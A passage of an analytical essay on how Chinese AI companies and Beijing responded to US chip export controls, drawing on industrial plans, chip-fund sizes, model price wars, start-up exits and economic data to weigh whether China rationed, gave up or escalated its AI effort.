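The rule's stated aim is to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models on American chips, which counts as rationing in this debate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. Both were close to the trade talks with China, so companies might reasonably suspect that Washington would soften the rule in a deal, and might wait before spending money to adapt to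 it.

### A crowded fortnight

The November rule is a less clean test than its exact date suggests, because some of the reaction came before 16 November and a comparison that starts on that date would miss it. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the rule was coming, and Chinese companies were hurrying to rent capacity abroad days before it appeared. Washington had already moved against a related loophole for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in May, as Stanciuc notes in *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (2026).

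Several other things happened at nearly the same time. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the industry's best-known critic of the controls, resigned the week before the rule came out and returned the week after. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China even though it held American licences. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes American AI companies cracking down on distillation the same month. A Chinese start-up that changed its plans in late November could have been reacting to any of these events.

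### How companies and lenders responded

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, reacted first. On 18 November he announced that the next Hunyuan model would take longer to train, which fits rationing better than discouragement. Chan quotes him as saying that Chinese companies would have less advanced computing power "no matter when" they had started leasing it abroad. He also expected them all to rely on domestic chips in the long run. That remark points towards escalation, but it was a forecast about the industry, not a commitment by Tencent.

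A day later, Alibaba warned that it might lower its data-centre target for 2032, though it said it was still assessing the effects of the rule. This warning is more ambiguous because the target is global and the rule makes foreign capacity harder to obtain. If Alibaba cuts only its foreign plans, it is probably rationed. If it also cuts its plans inside China while Chinese chips are available, discouragement becomes more likely.

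The clearest sudden change was in lending. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused work on a proposed $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. At the American price of about $550,000 for a server with eight B300 chips, the loan would pay for up to about 7,000 chips, far more than the rule's threshold. The chips' Malaysian destination and the Chinese customer were both obstacles to the deal.

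The pause is weak evidence of ByteDance's own effort, because the lenders made the decision. ByteDance had wanted the capacity and may still want it, so this is a clear case of rationing.

Suppliers were cautious too. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries covered by the rule, and that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. This happened well before the February deadline, and before anyone knew how many licences Washington would grant. The rule may therefore have cut supply in its first weeks by more than it requires.

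### What share prices can show

Investors also reacted, at least in part, to the rule. Over two weeks, shares in Z.ai fell 22% and shares in MiniMax, another Chinese model developer, fell 34%, according to The News International's *US rules target Chinese AI firms with risk of 30% downturn* (2026), which draws on Reuters. Huang resigned and Nvidia suspended some shipments during the same two weeks, so the whole fall can't be attributed to the rule. A better measure would be the price change on the first trading day after the announcement, minus the change in the wider market.

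Even that would not measure effort. A share price reflects expected profits, which could fall because a company was short of chips, giving up, or about to spend much more on worse hardware. The size of the falls fits the view that start-ups are more exposed than cloud companies. Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint expects start-ups such as Moonshot and DeepSeek to suffer more than Alibaba and Tencent, and training to be affected more than inference. Part of the reason, according to Benjamin Ho of the investment bank Maybank, is that Moonshot and MiniMax have few data centres of their own, so they would have to rent computing power from their competitors.

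These start-ups are also, according to contest theory, the companies most easily discouraged. If discouragement appears anywhere in China in 2027, it will probably be among them first.

### Threats without retaliation

The Chinese government objected strongly to the rule. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that on 17 November the foreign ministry called it economic coercion and promised "necessary measures". According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry asked for talks and said that China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way".

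Beijing had an easy way to carry out the threat. In November 2025 it had suspended for a year a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that chipmakers and weapons manufacturers use. As Stan points out, China could have restored the ban by letting the suspension lapse on 27 November 2026. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry instead extended the suspension on 24 November.

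The extension lasts only until 27 January 2027, so the threat remains. Stanciuc notes that the wider trade truce is also due to end in January. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, who saw the extension as "continued goodwill and flexibility". The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) describes the government as waiting to see how Washington enforces the rule, and Xi as wanting stable relations with the United States before a leadership congress in 2027.

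Retaliation would be a poor measure of how hard China is trying to compete in AI. Withholding gallium would hurt American manufacturers but wouldn't give Chinese laboratories any more computing power. Restraint is no easier to interpret, because China would want to keep the truce whether it was losing interest in the race or buying time for its chip factories.

### What would decide between the explanations?

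The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are an unusually good test of China's response. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress expected Chinese companies to have access to about one million rented H100-equivalents abroad at the end of 2026. If the companies lost all of that capacity, the H200s could replace about 60% of it. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips have apparently already cleared American controls, and the main obstacle is Beijing.

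If Beijing now lets in the Nvidia chips it earlier refused, that refusal probably depended on Chinese developers being able to rent Nvidia chips elsewhere. If it keeps them out while those developers are desperate for computing power, independence from American suppliers matters more to Beijing than keeping up in AI models over the next year or two. Beijing might also let the chips in as part of a trade deal, so the timing of an approval would matter.

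Another test is what companies do with money they can no longer spend abroad. Suppose a company planned to spend 50 billion yuan on computing in 2027, with 10 billion for renting foreign chips and 40 billion for its own hardware, but then lost access to the foreign chips. If it still spends 50 billion on computing, all of it in China, it is trying as hard as before. If it spends 60 billion, it is escalating. If it spends 42 billion although Chinese chips are available, and puts the other 8 billion into food delivery or share buybacks, it is easing off.

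An observer could easily miss this in the company's published accounts, because capital expenditure usually leaves out rent. The company that spent 42 billion yuan would report capital expenditure 2 billion above its plan, even though it had cut its spending on computing by 16%. To see the cut, an observer would have to add rent and capital expenditure together.

This test is harder to apply when Chinese chip factories are full, because a company may be unable to spend the money on Chinese chips for a year or more. Deposits and long-term purchase contracts would then be better evidence than deliveries. A company still intends to compete if it pays now for chips it will receive in 2028, but probably doesn't if it leaves the queue when its turn comes.

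Licence decisions will provide a third comparison once the February deadline passes. Washington may let some data centres keep their Chinese customers but not others. Rationed customers would stay where they were allowed to and otherwise look for replacements, perhaps in American data centres. Discouraged customers would let their leases run out even where they had permission to stay. A customer that left a licensed data centre and ordered Huawei chips would be making the same choice Beijing made when it kept out the H200.

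## How much of China's effort was planned before the controls?

Beijing turned away Nvidia chips in 2025 and 2026 partly to build up its own chip industry, but Chinese officials had wanted such an industry long before the October 2022 export controls. Money they would have spent anyway is not evidence of escalation. Evidence of a reaction to the controls would be policies that were larger or faster than the earlier plans implied, or different in content.

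### The plans of 2014 to 2019

In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for the chip industry. The Wire China's *Big Fund* (2025) gives the targets in translation. The government wanted sales to exceed 350 billion yuan in 2015 and then grow by more than 20% a year until 2020. It wanted large-scale production of 32/28-nanometre chips by 2015 and of 16/14-nanometre chips by 2020, and expected the main parts of the industry to reach an advanced international level by 2030. The first Big Fund began investing in chip companies under these guidelines.

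A year later, a committee under a vice premier, the State Strategic Advisory Committee for Building China into Manufacturing Superpower, added detail in its *Roadmap of Major Technical Domains for Made in China 2025* (2015). The roadmap projected that Chinese-made chips would meet 49% of domestic demand in 2020 and 75% in 2030, up from 41% in 2015. It also recommended enlarging the national chip fund or creating "phase II and phase III funds". The idea of a third fund therefore predates the 2022 controls by seven years.

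The roadmap accompanied a broader industrial plan, the State Council's *Made in China (2025)* (2015), which set a goal of sourcing 40% of "core basic components" and key materials within China by 2020, and 70% by 2025. These targets cover parts and materials for industries as varied as spacecraft, railways and household appliances, and do not single out chips, although commentators often quote the 70% as a chip target.

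China was pursuing self-reliance long before the controls. Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?* traces the aim to a high-technology programme of 1986 and a 15-year science plan of 2006, and argues that Made in China 2025, launched in 2015, was new mainly in its range and depth. Central government bodies had issued 445 policy documents to carry out the plan by the end of 2018. Beijing dropped the name after foreign criticism but kept the policy.

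The State Council gave AI its own plan in July 2017, the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*. The goals were for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The core AI industry was to reach 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030. The State Council acknowledged in the plan that China lacked high-end chips.

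The second Big Fund followed in October 2019. Other support was also growing quickly before the controls. Rhodium Group finds that state investment through government guidance funds, which combine public and private money to back favoured industries, rose more than fivefold between 2015 and 2020. Tax breaks for innovation grew by almost 29% a year from 2018 to 2022.

### Which targets did China miss?

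China missed its chip targets by a wide margin. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* estimates that Chinese-made chips met about 30% of domestic demand in 2025. A straight line between the roadmap's goals for 2020 and 2030 would have put the figure at 62%.

TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025) gives an even lower estimate. It forecast that factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, would produce $33.6 billion of chips in 2025, equal to about 18% of the $183 billion Chinese market.

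Part of the shortfall comes from how the planners counted. They put the share at 41% in 2015, whereas the research firm IC Insights put it at 10.2% in 2010 and 15.9% in 2020. The planners must have used a much more generous definition, so comparing their targets with outside estimates exaggerates the failure.

The IC Insights figures are a better test of the controls because they include a forecast made before the controls began. Shen reports in *China to fall far short of IC self-sufficiency goal by 2025* that in early 2021 the firm expected the share to reach 19.4% in 2025. TechInsights' figures imply that it ended up about a percentage point lower. The share rose by roughly 0.6 points a year in the 2010s and 0.5 points a year between 2020 and 2025, so its growth did not speed up after the controls.

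This is evidence about results rather than effort, because the controls also deprived Chinese factories of foreign tools. A share measured in money can also stay low because imported AI chips have become so expensive.

Chipmaking equipment is the main exception. CSIS reports that Chinese toolmakers supplied 10% to 15% of their home market before the controls tightened. Their share reached 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above a 30% target that CSIS attributes to Made in China 2025.

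Stockpiling may explain some of the latest jump in the domestic share. Suppose Chinese factories spend 25 billion yuan on domestic tools and 75 billion on foreign ones during a buying rush. If they then cut their foreign purchases to 46 billion, the domestic share rises from 25% to 35% even though Chinese toolmakers sell no more than before. But stockpiling can't explain the whole rise since 2021, because a rush to buy foreign tools would have pushed the domestic share down at first.

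### Was the third chip fund unusually large?

The third Big Fund has a registered capital of 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion), slightly more than the first two combined. Fortune (2024) suggested that American attempts to hold back China's chip industry could be motivating Beijing to invest more. The increase is smaller after adjusting for inflation and economic growth.

| Fund | Start | Registered capital | In 2024 prices | Share of that year's GDP |
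|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | September 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan | 162 billion yuan | 0.22% |
| Second | October 2019 | 204 billion yuan | 216 billion yuan | 0.21% |
| Third | May 2024 | 344 billion yuan | 344 billion yuan | 0.25% |

The capital figures come from a Reuters report in The Star, *China sets up third fund with US$47.5bil to boost semiconductor sector* (2024). The conversions use China's official consumer prices and GDP of about 64, 99 and 135 trillion yuan in the three years.

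In constant prices, the second fund was 33% larger than the first, and the third was 59% larger than the second. As a share of GDP, the first two were almost equal and the third was somewhat larger. At the same share of GDP as either earlier fund, the third would have had 280 to 290 billion yuan. It was therefore about 54 to 65 billion yuan ($7.5 billion to $9 billion) larger than it would have been at the earlier share, a difference of less than a fifth of the fund.

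Even that may overstate the change, because sources disagree about the size of the first fund. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association, reported it as 120 billion yuan at launch. On that figure, the second fund was 54% larger than the first in constant prices, so the 59% increase that followed was hardly an acceleration.

The timing was also typical. eeNews Europe points out that the funds have come every five years, and the third arrived only a few months early.

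The third fund differed from the first two more in its priorities than in its size or timing. The first two helped to finance chip factories such as SMIC's and YMTC's, while Reuters reported that chipmaking equipment would be a main focus of the third. Until recently, according to CSIS, the government put most of its resources into manufacturing because it assumed that China could keep buying Western technology. The controls on chipmaking equipment undermined that assumption. But the 2015 roadmap had already called for Chinese-made equipment, so the controls seem to have made an existing goal a higher priority.

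These comparisons cover only the national funds. CSIS puts public funding for the chip industry since 2014 at about $150 billion, and much state support takes the form of local investment, tax breaks and cheap bank loans. This other support could have grown faster or slower than the Big Fund after 2022.

### Did the controls create willing customers?

For decades, officials had pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips, with disappointing results. Beijing could pay for factories, but it had much more trouble finding willing customers for them, because foreign chips were generally better and a phone maker that switched to a worse one risked losing sales.

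CSIS argues that the controls solved this problem. A company that feared losing its foreign supplier now had its own reason to try a Chinese one, and Chinese chipmakers could plan around its orders. If this is right, the controls' most important effect would barely show up in government budgets, because the same subsidies would achieve more.

The evidence on equipment partly supports the argument. CSIS believes Chinese toolmakers gained mostly in tools for older chips, such as those made at 28 nanometres, which the 2022 factory rule did not cover. Buyers could still get foreign tools for many of these production lines, so a shortage can't fully explain why they chose Chinese ones. They may have feared future controls, followed official instructions or found that the Chinese tools had become good enough.

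Official instructions also became stricter. Companies told Rhodium Group that discrimination against foreign suppliers had already become more formal and more national in scope around 2015. In 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecommunications operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027, which goes further than a preference for Chinese products.

The ministry may have been responding to American policy on Huawei as well as to the chip controls. Washington had been paying small American telecommunications companies to remove Huawei equipment, and an order to remove American chips from Chinese networks would be an obvious reply. Procurement rules are still a clearer break with earlier policy than the size of the third Big Fund, because they force customers to give up products they already use.

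### Why the break is hard to date

American pressure had begun to change Chinese policy years before October 2022, so policy before that date is not a normal baseline for comparison. In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment that had broken the terms of a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and had to halt its main operations within weeks. The department lifted the ban in July, after the company agreed to pay a $1 billion fine.

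The ZTE ban showed Chinese officials and executives how quickly Washington could shut down a large company. When the Trump administration cut off Huawei in 2019, Huawei began replacing its American suppliers. CSIS reports that Huawei's later Pura 70 phones contained 33 components from China and only five from elsewhere. YMTC also began a campaign in 2019 to remove American technology from its supply chain.

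The Chinese leadership drew a similar lesson. In a speech published in 2020, Xi Jinping called for an "independent, controllable, safe, and reliable" domestic supply system that could keep the economy running in extreme circumstances, according to Rhodium Group. The speech came two years before the controls on AI chips, but it may well have been a response to the treatment of ZTE and Huawei.

The answer depends on whether the break is dated to 2018 or 2022. If it came in 2022, Xi's speech, YMTC's campaign and the second Big Fund were all part of the earlier path, and China's later behaviour looks mostly like a continuation. If it came in 2018, they were part of the reaction, which then looks much larger. The 2022 date is more suitable for studying the AI chip controls in particular, and the 2018 date for studying American pressure in general.

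Only the policies of 2014 to 2017 can serve as a baseline unaffected by the ZTE and Huawei cases. The third Big Fund was about 18% larger as a share of GDP than the first, which dates from that period. That is a modest increase for a country that had seen two of its largest technology companies cut off from American chips and had then faced controls on the whole country.

Chinese policy also helped provoke the American measures. In 2018 the United States placed tariffs on Chinese goods from industries in the Made in China 2025 plan, and at about the same time it tightened export controls and foreign investment screening. Each side was partly responding to the other, much as in Richardson's model of an arms race, so no single date separates China's own plans from its response to Washington.

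### AI policy after the controls

In August 2025 the State Council issued its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), or AI Plus. It calls for adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It covers fields including science, industry, consumer goods and public administration, and promises support for AI chips, very large computing clusters and open-source AI.

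The 2017 plan measured success by the size of the AI industry and its rank in the world, whereas AI Plus measures it by use. The controls are not the most likely cause of this change. The earlier plan already called for AI in factories, hospitals and farms, and by the time of AI Plus, chatbots had made a much wider range of uses practical. Official support for open source is also older than the controls. Jin and colleagues find it in the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015 and in the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025.

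Beijing also set up a state AI fund in January 2025, with an initial $8.2 billion. That is about a sixth of the third chip fund's capital and just over 1% of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026.

The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, released in March 2026, is the first since the controls. Kreab's *Weekly China Insight* (2026) notes that the plan gives computing power its own chapter and mentions AI far more often than chips. The consultancy sees a shift from judging success mainly by self-sufficiency in chips to using AI throughout the economy. The plan keeps the previous plan's target of increasing research spending by more than 7% a year.

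The unchanged research target is evidence against a sudden acceleration, though it covers every field and could hide a large increase for AI. The new emphasis on AI is harder to interpret. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that the plan is the first since the current kind of AI became popular. Any government writing a plan in 2026 would have paid more attention to AI and computing power than it did in 2021.

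### What prize is China pursuing?

Whether China has given up depends on what it was trying to achieve. Many American policymakers assume the goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. In 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. A country with that goal would put as much computing power as it could into training ever more capable models.

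Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify assumptions behind this view, including that AGI would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else and that a rival is racing for it or soon will be. They doubt both and do not believe that an AGI race is under way. They also argue that an American race would make a Chinese one more likely. If so, Washington could make the second assumption true by acting on it.

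Chinese policy texts contain evidence for both sides. AI Plus is a detailed programme running to 2035, and it never mentions AGI. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* similarly argues that the new five-year plan treats AI as a general-purpose technology to spread through the economy, not just as a contest at the frontier. Kyle Chan likewise told Congress that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models and wide adoption.

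But the 2017 plan aimed for world leadership in AI theory and technology as well as applications, and the government has not withdrawn that goal. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the new plan as the first major national policy document to mention AGI. When officials let companies apply for limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, they wanted the chips used for training, which would make little sense if the government cared only about adoption.

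The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, used it in April 2023, soon after ChatGPT had made such systems famous. The term alone therefore doesn't show whether an official who writes it into a plan is thinking of superhuman machines or better office software.

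On balance, the texts suggest that the state's main goal is adoption and that it wants to stay close enough to the frontier to benefit from any breakthrough. AI Plus sets numerical targets and dates for adoption, while the references to general AI are brief and vague. Companies may have different goals. DeepSeek describes AGI as its aim, and the State Council's priorities are weak evidence of how DeepSeek's founder would use more chips.

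A preference for adoption could easily look like discouragement. In Tullock's contest model, a laggard that values the prize half as much as the leader cuts its effort by the same amount as one that pays twice as much per chip. Someone who saw only how many chips the laggard used for frontier training could not tell whether the controls had discouraged it or it had always valued the prize less.

Whether China has given up should therefore be judged against its own earlier ambitions, not against American spending at the frontier. Chinese officials have not publicly lowered those ambitions. They kept the 2030 goal of world leadership after the controls and later added general AI to the five-year plan. Such statements are easy to make, but a government that had given up on the frontier would have had no need to make them.

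## Could the price war or the economic slowdown explain the same behaviour?

Older industrial plans are only one reason Chinese companies might have behaved the same way without American controls. Developers were also cutting prices to win customers from each other, and the economy was weakening. Either could make a company stop training large models. The weak economy also gave the state a reason to spend more on AI.

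### How the price war began

Developers charge for their models by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. On 6 May 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V2 at 1 yuan per million tokens of input and 2 yuan per million tokens of output, roughly 1% of what OpenAI charged for its best model. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* attributes the low price to two design changes. The first divides the model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each token. The second compresses the data the model stores about text it has already processed, so that one chip can serve more users at once.

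Within 16 days, five large companies had responded to this small one with lower prices. According to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*, ByteDance priced its Doubao model at 0.8 yuan per million tokens on 15 May, and on 21 May Alibaba cut the price of Qwen-Long from 20 yuan to 0.5 yuan. Four hours later, Baidu made two of its models free. Tencent and iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, cut their prices the next day (Zheng, 2024, *Tencent, iFlytek Join China's LLM Price War*).

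The companies had little to lose by cutting the prices of their AI models. Caixin (2024) reports that Baidu's cloud business earned 4.7 billion yuan in one quarter, of which AI models and related services accounted for 6.9%, or about 320 million yuan. A cheap model could also attract customers who would then pay for storage and computing. According to China Daily, Alibaba said it cut prices to speed up the use of AI in China.

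Price wars are also common in China, including in industries with no shortage of chips. Fortune (2024) compares the AI price war with those in e-commerce, consumer devices and electric cars, and notes that China already had more than 200 large language models. A July 2025 Xinhua report describes officials summoning solar-panel makers to discuss "disorderly" low-price competition. Too many sellers with similar products can explain the May 2024 price cuts without US chip export controls, which had last been updated seven months earlier.

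The large cloud companies evidently had enough chips for inference when they cut prices in May 2024, even if they didn't have enough for training. Every free request uses processor time, so a company with a serious shortage would have been unlikely to give its models away.

The controls may still have contributed indirectly to the price war. DeepSeek trained V2 on Nvidia's weakened H800s, and a developer with limited hardware has more reason than others to economise. If scarcity led to V2's cheaper design, and that design led to the price war, treating the price war as a wholly separate cause would understate the effect of the controls. But an efficient model saves money for any company with customers, so DeepSeek might well have built one anyway.

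### Cheap models and expensive ones in 2026

In 2026 some prices rose steeply while others kept falling. 钛媒体's *涨价的智谱 vs 降价的DeepSeek* reports the increases up to June, and Jiang's *AI for less* (2026) reports most of the cuts.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| March | Alibaba Cloud | AI computing and storage up 5% to 34% |
| By June | Zhipu (Z.ai) | Three rounds of increases, with models up by at least 30% |
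| By June | Tencent Cloud | Top business subscription to its AI coding and office tools up 154% |
| Late May | DeepSeek | V4-Pro down 75% |
| Late May | Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.5 down by up to 99% |
| June | Tencent | Hy-MT2-Pro down almost 70% |
| June | MiniMax | New M3 models at half price |
| August | DeepSeek | V4-Pro output up from 6 yuan per million tokens to 13.5, or 27 at busy times |

Companies mostly raised prices for professional users and cut them for developers choosing a model to build on. Some discounts were smaller than they looked. Alibaba's 50% discount on its newest model was part of a midyear shopping festival, and ByteDance's half-price video model was a "Mini" version of an existing one.

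Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) attributes the cuts largely to technical progress, and quotes a technician who says DeepSeek's V4 models need only 27% of the computing power of the previous generation. That explains how V4-Pro could be cheap, but its list price fell to a quarter of what it had been while the model cost about the same to run. Competition for developers is a better explanation for that cut.

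A price cut could also mean that a company has given up on building the best model and is selling a mediocre one cheaply to recover some of its costs. DeepSeek is an unlikely example. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, based on leaked minutes of an investor meeting, describes a founder who considers advanced machine intelligence the only problem worth solving at present. To distinguish this motive from competition for users, an observer would have to check the company's next releases, because only a company still competing would replace its cheap model.

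### What the reported averages measure

The rise in the average price from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan so far in 2026 is often quoted as evidence that the price war is over. 第一财经's *中国信通院：2026年词元服务价格明显回升* (2026) gives both figures, which come from a report of 23 October 2026 by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. According to The Paper, a Shanghai news site, the report uses monitoring data from January to August, so the 13.46 yuan average is not a figure for the first half of the year.

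CAICT converted the companies' different price lists to a common unit, presumably a million tokens. In June it had opened a monitoring platform covering more than 100 models on over 30 services, according to 经济参考报's *全国首个Token服务性能监测平台发布* (2026).

An average like this can double without any existing model becoming more expensive. Suppose a market has a cheap model at 4 yuan and a flagship at 9.60, for an average of 6.80. If the cheap model falls to 2 yuan and a better model replaces the flagship at 24.92, the average rises to 13.46. The CAICT figures therefore fit a market split between cheaper basic models and more expensive new flagships at least as well as they fit a general price increase.

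List prices are also a poor guide to what customers pay. Wang Yuntao, an engineer at CAICT, explained in August 2026 that different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and that one school arithmetic problem used up to ten times as many tokens on some services as on others. When a customer sends the same long document repeatedly, a service can also reuse its earlier work (caching) and charge less, but Wang says some services reuse 90% of the text and bill as if they had reused 10%. If reused text costs a tenth of the normal price, the customer would pay 91% of the full price instead of 19%.

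### Scarce chips or market power?

Higher prices could mean that developers are short of chips, or that customers have become dependent enough to pay more. The Paper reports that China consumed about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, nearly four times as many as in December. A smaller supply of chips could not by itself have raised both prices and usage, so demand must have grown. Caixin's *The AI Token Takeover in China* (2026) attributes the growth to coding tools and AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and says demand grew far more than many executives had expected.

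Prices rose abroad too, according to CAICT. Typical foreign models released in 2026 cost an average of 117.8 yuan, almost nine times the Chinese average. American developers can buy any Nvidia chip they can afford, so export controls can't explain their price increases. Heavier use, larger models and more expensive memory probably caused some of the rise in China, as they did elsewhere.

DeepSeek's August price list contains evidence for both explanations. The price doubles at busy times, which encourages customers to wait and suggests that the company is short of capacity. But even the off-peak price was more than twice the old one, and a shortage doesn't explain why DeepSeek would charge more when it had spare capacity. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek涨价背后* (2026) connects the increase to the company's reported plans to go public, which would give it a reason to show more revenue. Chen's *Chinese AI firms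 shift toward monetization* (2026) likewise describes leading developers as seeking a better return on their investment.

Chinese developers seem to have limited market power, at least for ordinary models. Analysts at Bank of America Securities, quoted by Jiang, see only small differences in ability between the main Chinese developers, so customers can easily switch. Yet Doubao lost only 1.8% of its monthly users in May 2026, after ByteDance announced higher charges, though many of the remaining users may have been on the free version.

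A better test would compare prices for the same model on different services. Anyone may run an open-weight model, so a company that charges more for its own model than rival services do has some market power. If every service raises its price at once, higher computing costs are the more likely reason.

### Why revenue does not pay for training

Chinese models do a great deal of work for very little money. Vercel, an American company that passes software developers' requests on to AI models, found that open-weight models handled 29% of its tokens in June 2026 but received less than 4% of the spending, according to 虎嗅网. Anthropic handled 32% of the tokens and received 61%. Per token, it earned about 14 times as much. (Vercel estimated spending from list prices, and not all open-weight models are Chinese.)

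MiniMax's audited accounts for 2025 show the consequences. It had revenue of $79 million and a gross margin of 25.4%, which left about $20 million after the direct costs of serving its customers. It spent $253 million on research and development, so its gross profit covered about one month of that spending and investors funded the rest. Zhipu was in a similar position, with revenue of 724 million yuan and an adjusted net loss of 3.18 billion yuan.

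A start-up like this has to persuade investors to finance each new model. If they refuse, it will stop training even if it has plenty of chips and its founders are as ambitious as ever. Export controls could make investors refuse, but so could a price war that destroys the profits they hoped for.

### The start-ups that stopped

01.AI is the best-known case. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, founded it in 2023 and said that November that it had stockpiled enough Nvidia chips for about 18 months. In January 2025 the company gave up training very large models. It set up a joint laboratory with Alibaba, and much of its training team reportedly moved there. Lee said only the largest companies could afford such models and that 01.AI would concentrate on smaller, cheaper ones. Within a few months it was selling business software built on DeepSeek's models.

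Baichuan, which the search-engine entrepreneur Wang Xiaochuan founded in 2023, withdrew more gradually. It raised 5 billion yuan in July 2024, so it did not obviously lack money then. In January 2025 it released a medical model trained from scratch, but the one it released that August was built on an Alibaba Qwen model. Wang attributed the withdrawal to a decision to focus on medicine. Little is publicly known about Baichuan's chip supply.

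The timing fits the price war slightly better than the controls. 01.AI stopped about eight months after the price cuts of May 2024 and 15 months after the rules of October 2023. The rules of December 2024 came only a month before the decision, but they dealt mainly with China's ability to make its own chips, and 01.AI was using Nvidia's. But a stockpile delays the effect of a ban, which weakens this argument. Lee's 18-month stockpile would have run out around May 2025, and a company planning its next large model would have had to consider where to get chips after that.

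Start-ups could probably afford a single training run. Wang Yuntao puts the training cost of DeepSeek-V3 at about $5.6 million, and Lee said 01.AI had spent about $3 million on its best model of 2024. But DeepSeek's figure leaves out salaries and failed experiments, and a developer has to train a new model every few months as rivals improve. By early 2025 those rivals were also giving away excellent models. A start-up that could build on DeepSeek or Qwen for free would have had trouble explaining to investors why it needed to train its own model.

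In contest theory this is called discouragement, but the leader that discouraged 01.AI was probably Chinese. A start-up can fall too far behind DeepSeek and Alibaba to catch up, whether or not China is falling behind the United States. Such exits may even concentrate China's effort, since the engineers usually find work at a stronger laboratory. In a leaked transcript that The Low Down published, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told investors that China's shortage of AI talent was temporary because so many people were training in the field.

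### Who kept training?

If money was the main constraint, companies with other income should have kept training large models while start-ups dropped out. That is roughly what happened. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance continued, as did Xiaomi, which earns its money from phones and cars. DeepSeek could rely on the hedge fund that created it. Of the six start-ups that Chinese media called the "AI tigers", two withdrew and four (Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun) continued.

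This test is weaker than it looks because rich companies also own more chips. Alibaba may have outlasted 01.AI because of its profits, its data centres or both.

Zhipu is a clearer comparison. The US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025, the same month that 01.AI gave up. If the controls had been driving start-ups out, Zhipu should have been among the first to go, but it then released several generations of its GLM models. Neither 01.AI nor Baichuan was on the list when it withdrew. One difference was funding. Zhipu received investments from state-backed funds in several cities during 2025 and later raised more through its Hong Kong listing.

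Western start-ups were giving up training large models at about the same time. Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection in March 2024, Amazon hired the founders of Adept that June, and Google hired those of Character.AI in August. All three start-ups had trained their own large models, and none faced export controls. Their exits suggest that training had become too expensive for many small companies in China and elsewhere, and that China would have lost some of its model developers even without the controls.

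Raising money became easier for the surviving developers. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek closed its first outside financing round in mid-2026, with Tencent and the battery maker CATL among the investors. Within weeks it was discussing a second round of at least 10 billion yuan at a proposed valuation of 480 billion yuan or more, though those talks were in doubt by late July. This makes future exits easier to interpret. If a developer with billions in cash stops training in 2027, after the restrictions on renting chips abroad, a lack of money will no longer be a plausible reason.

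### How weak was the economy?

The economic slowdown began before the October 2022 controls and deepened after them. The table uses Chinese official statistics and shows annual changes, except for land sales, which are in trillions of yuan.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property investment | +4.4% | −10.0% | −9.6% | −10.6% | −17.2% |
| All fixed investment | +4.9% | +5.1% | +3.0% | +3.2% | −3.8% |
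| Private fixed investment | +7.0% | +0.9% | −0.4% | −0.1% | −6.4% |
| Consumer prices | +0.9% | +2.0% | +0.2% | +0.2% | 0.0% |
| Factory prices | +8.1% | +4.1% | −3.0% | −2.2% | −2.6% |
| Local governments' land sales | 8.7 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.2 |

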